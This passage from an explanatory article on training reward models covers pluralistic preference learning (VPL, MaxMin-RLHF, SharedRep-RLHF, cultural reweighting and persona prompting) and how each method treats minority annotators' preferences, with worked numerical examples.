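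The models were least consistent about personal freedom and religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. If so, training had not reduced those views to one simple principle. A model can also pass their test by ignoring the differences between steps. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and its choices changed little from step to step, although it ranked the steps correctly when it compared them directly.

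Context can also change the finer distinctions. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but rankings within subjects such as harm and fairness shifted. The rate at which a model traded one outcome for another changed by a factor of 2.47 at the median. With a change of that size, a model that treated one life in one region as equal to two in another might treat it as equal to about five when the writing task changed. In a related test ranking countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, was the least. These shifts are evidence against a single fixed set of simple values, but they do not show that people would endorse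 how the models respond to context.

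## Training methods that keep minority preferences and their costs

Developers can choose how a model's reward model learns from people who disagree, whether or not the model's values become simpler with training. The right method depends on why a group's preferences were lost. If the reward model doesn't distinguish between the people judging, it needs information about them. If the majority outvotes a group, developers can change how they combine the groups' rewards. If a group supplies too few comparisons, its reward model can also learn from other people's comparisons.

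### Inferring a person's type from a few choices

Suppose again that students don't mention their family's income. Better-off students, 90% of the total, choose reply A (without the Pell Grant) 80% of the time, and low-income students choose it 30% of the time. A student who picks the grant reply once has a 28% chance of being low-income, by Bayes' rule:

0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.28

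After three such picks in a row, the chance is 83%. If only 1% of students had low incomes, three picks would raise the chance to 30%, and it would take five to reach 84%. Each member of a rarer group therefore has to make more choices before a system can recognise them.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, built this kind of inference into a reward model. Their method, VPL, has three parts:

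1. An encoder network reads several choices by one person and outputs a probability distribution over z, a short list of numbers that stands for the person's type.
2. The reward model receives z along with the reply, so the same reply can get different scores for different people.
3. Training makes each person's choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model, minus a penalty for how far the distribution over z moves from a fixed starting distribution.

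Nobody has to name the types or collect demographic details, but the dataset must record which choices came from the same person. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it measures the extra bits needed to describe the person. The break-even rule therefore applies to each individual. Describing a person's type must save more bits in describing their choices than it adds.

In one test, two simulated users agreed on the best and worst of four kinds of pet but disagreed about the middle two. On the disputed pairs, a single score was right 63% of the time, distributional preference learning, which does not identify individual users, 71%, and VPL 100%. A harder test used simulated users who each judged replies by one criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty. VPL raised accuracy from 50% to 75% with two types of user, but only from 53% to 61% with four. The researchers had removed the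 pairs on which all users agreed, so the single score was bound to do badly. Real people are harder to sort, and in the LoRe experiments VPL did slightly worse than a single score on new PRISM participants.

Choosing the questions well can reduce the number each person has to answer. In a simulated task, Poddar and colleagues picked the comparisons whose answers would reveal most about z, and the system adapted equally well with half as many. Scores also varied far more for some values of z than for others, so they replaced each raw score with the average probability that the person would prefer the reply to the alternatives, which is a Borda count for one person instead of for the whole population.

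*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* proposes a cruder method, PA-RLHF. The method averages the embeddings of each rater's preferred replies, adds a measure of length, and sorts the raters into clusters. Each cluster gets its own reward model, so no model needs a person's type as an input. The test used 60 simulated raters in three groups, which preferred concise, detailed or technical replies. The clusters only partly matched the true groups, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

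| Group | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Mode 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Mode 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |

The agreement gap fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points, and every group gained. Mode 1 went from the best fitted group to the worst fitted. The paper calls Mode 1 the majority, although the simulation assigned 20 raters to each group. The single model's overall accuracy was worse than chance, so some of the improvement comes from a weak starting point.

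Sorting people by their choices can also produce false groups. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B and chooses at random four times. The people who pick A at least three times will have picked it 80% of the time on average, and those who pick B at least three times will look like an equally firm opposing camp. Separate reward models would fit both camps' recorded choices well but predict new choices no better than chance. Developers can detect such false groups only by testing the models on choices not used in the sorting.

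### Raising the worst-off group's reward

Separate rewards are enough when each person can get a different reply. If everyone has to share one policy, the developer still has to decide whose reward counts for how much. Matching the split among judges, as Xiao and colleagues proposed, would give a small group its preferred reply only in proportion to its votes. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off:

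maximise over π: (minimum over groups u of the average of r_u(y)) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r_u is group u's reward model, and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. To find the groups, the method starts with several reward models. It assigns each person to the model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats the assignment and refitting. It then trains the policy, at each step finding the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updating the policy to raise that group's reward.

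Suppose a third college reply, C, gives the same advice as A and adds one sentence about the grant. The table shows how many points each reply is worth to each group.

| Reply | Better-off students (90%) | Low-income students (10%) | Average over all students |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no grant | 80 | 30 | 75 |
| B: mostly about the grant | 20 | 70 | 25 |
| C: one sentence about the grant | 68 | 68 | 68 |

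If we ignore the penalty, a policy that maximises the average gives everyone A, while MaxMin gives everyone C. Low-income students gain 38 points, better-off students lose 12, and the average falls by 7. MaxMin would still choose C if low-income students were 1% of the total, because its objective doesn't include group sizes. Without reply C, the best MaxMin policy would give A and B equally often, which is worth 50 points to each group and lowers the average by 25 instead of 7.

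The result also depends on where each group's scale starts. Adding 50 points to every reward for the low-income students would not change their predicted choices, but every reply would then appear to give them at least 80 points, and MaxMin would choose A. The method therefore needs rewards that are comparable between groups, which pairwise choices alone do not provide.

Chakraborty and colleagues first showed that a single reward model can fit a small group badly. When two simulated groups were the same size, the model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the model predicted 71.6% of the first group's choices and 42.0% of the second's.

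Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model in different ways and had GPT-4 compare its replies with those of the original. Across three pairs of groups, GPT-4 favored the MaxMin replies for the worse-served group 54.5% to 57.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% to 46.0% for a single reward trained on the lopsided data. However, they describe training the MaxMin reward models on an even split of users, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward trained on an even split, which reached 52.0% to 53.7%. MaxMin's advantage over that reward was about 1 to 6 points, measured on 50 prompts.

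### Borrowing data for a small group

MaxMin does not weight groups by size when it trains the policy, but each group's reward model still learns only from that group's comparisons. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated one of the earlier experiments, in which a majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. MaxMin came close to serving both groups equally only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data.

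The known bound on the error in a group's reward model shrinks in proportion to 1/√N_u, where N_u is the number of comparisons the group supplies. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 1% group supplies 100, so its bound is about ten times as large as one based on all the data. MaxMin makes such errors more serious because it trains the policy to help the worst-off group using that group's inaccurate reward model.

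Their remedy applies LoRe's structure to groups instead of individuals. If θ_u is the list of weights that group u's reward puts on the embedding, then

θ_u = B × w_u

B is a matrix of K shared features, learned from everybody, and w_u is the group's own mixture of those features. Mukherjee and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. The bound can't hold for a group that supplies no comparisons, since only the group's own choices can determine its mixture. But K was 2 or 16 in the experiments, so each group's mixture has few numbers to estimate.

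The tests of the method used film reviews and school maths. In the maths test, the majority mainly wanted short answers and the minority mainly wanted guiding questions, but both gave some weight to correctness. The table shows the minority's average score. Training with the true rewards gave 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths.

| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
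|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small. On maths, it hurt once the minority supplied 15% of the data, perhaps because the group then had enough comparisons of its own and the shared features limited what it could learn. The largest gain came when the minority supplied 5% of the data, where the policy's win rate against one trained on the true rewards rose from 5% to 25%. An unlucky training run may have exaggerated this gain, because MaxMin did worse at 5% than at 1%, which a shortage of data can't explain. The two groups also shared a preference in both tests by design, which favours a method that borrows data.

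SharedRep-RLHF still uses the MaxMin objective, which requires more data than maximising an average because the learner has to identify the worst-off group correctly. Mukherjee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the data needed. The bound includes a term that grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures how clearly that group stands apart from the others, so halving Δ multiplies the term by 16.

### Giving less weight to unusual judgements

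A small dataset also contains mistakes, and a model trained on it may learn them. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, try to limit this with the help of a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data. They fine-tune a separate reward model for each of seven countries in PRISM, including Chile, Mexico and New Zealand. First they filter out comparisons that the global model already predicts well. Then they give each remaining comparison a weight:

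W = min(1, e^((r₊ − r₋)/β))

Here r₊ and r₋ are the global model's scores for the reply the person chose and the one they rejected. At β = 1, a comparison has a weight of 0.61 if the global model scores the rejected reply 0.5 points higher than the chosen one, and 0.05 if the gap is 3 points.

The argument for this weighting is that some labels are mistakes. Suppose people mark the wrong reply 10% of the time. If the world splits 55 to 45 over two replies, a vote for the less popular one has an 88% chance of being sincere. If the split is 95 to 5, the chance is only 32%, so the vote is probably a mistake. But this assumes that the country's people are split the same way as the world. If 80% of them sincerely prefer the globally unpopular reply, a vote for it has a 97% chance of being sincere. Its weight would still be low, because the weight depends only on the global model.

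The method can therefore discount the preferences that make a country distinctive. The table shows average accuracy with one of the two reward models that Oh and colleagues tested. The last column covers only the choices the global model gets wrong, about 41% of the total.

| Training | All choices | Choices the global model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.1% | 27.4% |
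| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Weighting alone removed a third of what ordinary fine-tuning had learned about distinctive choices and also lowered overall accuracy. Combining weighting with filtering improved on ordinary fine-tuning in both columns, so the full method doesn't simply erase differences. But the tuned settings lost 12 points on distinctive choices for a gain of less than one point overall. Oh and colleagues don't consider a high score in the last column necessarily good, because the model could have learned extreme or mistaken judgements. On the other, larger reward model, the best version beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.15 points.

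One of the most divergent replies in the data ended in stray program code, and choosing it was probably a mistake. Another was a blunt remark about a political party, and choosing it could reflect a preference for frankness. New Zealand's model did best with the weakest weighting tested, which suggests that stronger weighting removed something useful.

PRISM participants scored every reply, and these scores could help separate mistaken choices from sincere preferences. One Canadian scored two replies about Nietzsche 92 and 52, and that comparison received a weight of 0.25. A Chilean's near-tie between two replies about cheating in exams, scored 94 and 93, received a higher weight of 0.5. Using people's own scores, or checking whether others from the same country agree, would test sincerity more directly than measuring distance from the global model.

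### Telling a model who is judging

A developer with few judgements from a group might ask a language model to supply more by answering as a member of that group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* tested this with 23 open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, which rated texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness on a five-point scale. For each group, it scored how similar the distribution of a model's ratings was to that of real annotators. A score of 1 means the two match exactly.

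Without any description of the annotator, the models matched white and college-educated annotators best. Adding a description, such as the annotator's race or gender, helped base models match every group a little better. For instruction-tuned models, which people normally use, the average effect was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Similarity rose for white annotators and men, and fell for Asian and Black annotators and women. For Black annotators, it fell by 0.033 overall and by 0.074 on offensiveness, the latter equivalent to moving about 30% of the model's ratings one step further from theirs. Describing the annotator as a Black woman lowered similarity by 0.087, the largest effect in the study. Larger models generally matched people better, but a description helped them no more than it helped smaller models.

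The models seem to have relied on stereotypes. The table compares the actual difference between each group's average rating and everyone's with the amount the description shifted instruction-tuned models' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group and task | Real difference | Shift in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
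| White annotators, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models exaggerated a real difference in the first row and produced one that didn't exist in the second. Improvements don't always show that a model has captured a group's view, either. The models rated texts as less polite than people did, so any description that raised their ratings brought them closer to the annotators. Only 5 of the 11 descriptions moved politeness ratings in the direction the group actually differed.

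Describing the person's values, as in EVALUESTEER, or showing the model a few of their choices might avoid such stereotypes.

### Group labels and personal data

Methods that need group labels are limited by those labels. Oh and colleagues warn that countries contain minorities too, and that a national reward model can let the majority outweigh them just as a global one can. SharedRep-RLHF assumes that the developer knows everyone's group. Methods that try to treat groups alike also assume this, including Li and colleagues' FaRM, which brings the scores of answers from different perspectives closer together. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, build fairness constraints into reward-model training. One of these, demographic parity, requires the same pattern of outcomes in every group. Like FaRM's objective, it can conflict with fitting the preferences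 of groups that want different things.

Inferring a person's type from their choices avoids fixed labels but creates a personal profile, which may reveal a religion or illness the person never mentioned. Gârbacea lists filter bubbles, psychological manipulation and value lock-in, where a system holds people to their earlier preferences, as risks. The proposed solution is to personalise within limits, with safety rules that apply to everyone.

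Gârbacea also argues that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. This can be true when each person gets a different reply and the system has enough data to choose it well. It isn't true of a shared policy. In the MaxMin example, better-off students lose 12 points. When data are scarce, a personalised system may also misjudge someone's type and serve them worse than a single score would.

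### Errors, evidence or votes

Whether a developer should accept these costs depends partly on why annotators' judgements count, because each reason implies a different duty towards rare judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have the authority to make decisions that bind the developer even when the developer disagrees.

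| Role of annotators | What a rare judgement is | What the developer owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Probably a misreading of what the designers want | Nothing, if the designers disagree with it |
| Evidence about facts | A clue, as good as the annotator's knowledge | A check, and extra weight if the annotator is better placed to know |
| Evidence about a community | Part of the spread of opinion | A place in proportion to how common it is |
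| Authority | A representative's vote | A fair procedure, which may include extra weight for minorities |

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project is Coyne's clearest example of extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they preferred applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Even then, a rare judgement can matter if the designers want the model to reflect the public or get the facts right.

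One annotator has no right to decide how a chatbot treats millions of people. In Coyne's view, a group of annotators can gain some authority to decide this if the group is a random or representative sample and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. That authority does not automatically protect minorities, because groups often settle disagreements by majority vote. But people have more reason to accept losing a vote if they can expect to win others. Low-income students who lose every comparison about financial aid have less reason to accept the result, which strengthens the case for giving their votes more weight.

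Coyne uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for ignoring a minority's preferences when there is an ethical duty to consider them. It can happen when developers want annotators to represent the public but use methods suited to extension, such as removing annotators who often disagree or treating their disagreement as noise.

Coyne recommends separating the questions that annotators answer and handling each according to its kind. Designers can decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral. Whether it gave the right dose of a medicine is a matter of fact. Whether it is offensive to repeat a word from a popular song depends on what the community thinks, and deciding whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy calls for democratic input.

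This division also helps developers choose a training method. Giving less weight to unusual judgements makes sense for medicine doses, where an outlier is often a mistake, unless the annotator knows something others don't. For offensive words, it would distort the spread of opinion the developer is trying to measure. MaxMin fits best where annotators have authority and fairness requires protecting the worst-off group. A language model told to answer as a Black annotator doesn't have that authority, which depends on who the annotators are and how the developer chose them. Its answers could only be evidence of what Black annotators think, and the instruction made them worse evidence on offensiveness.
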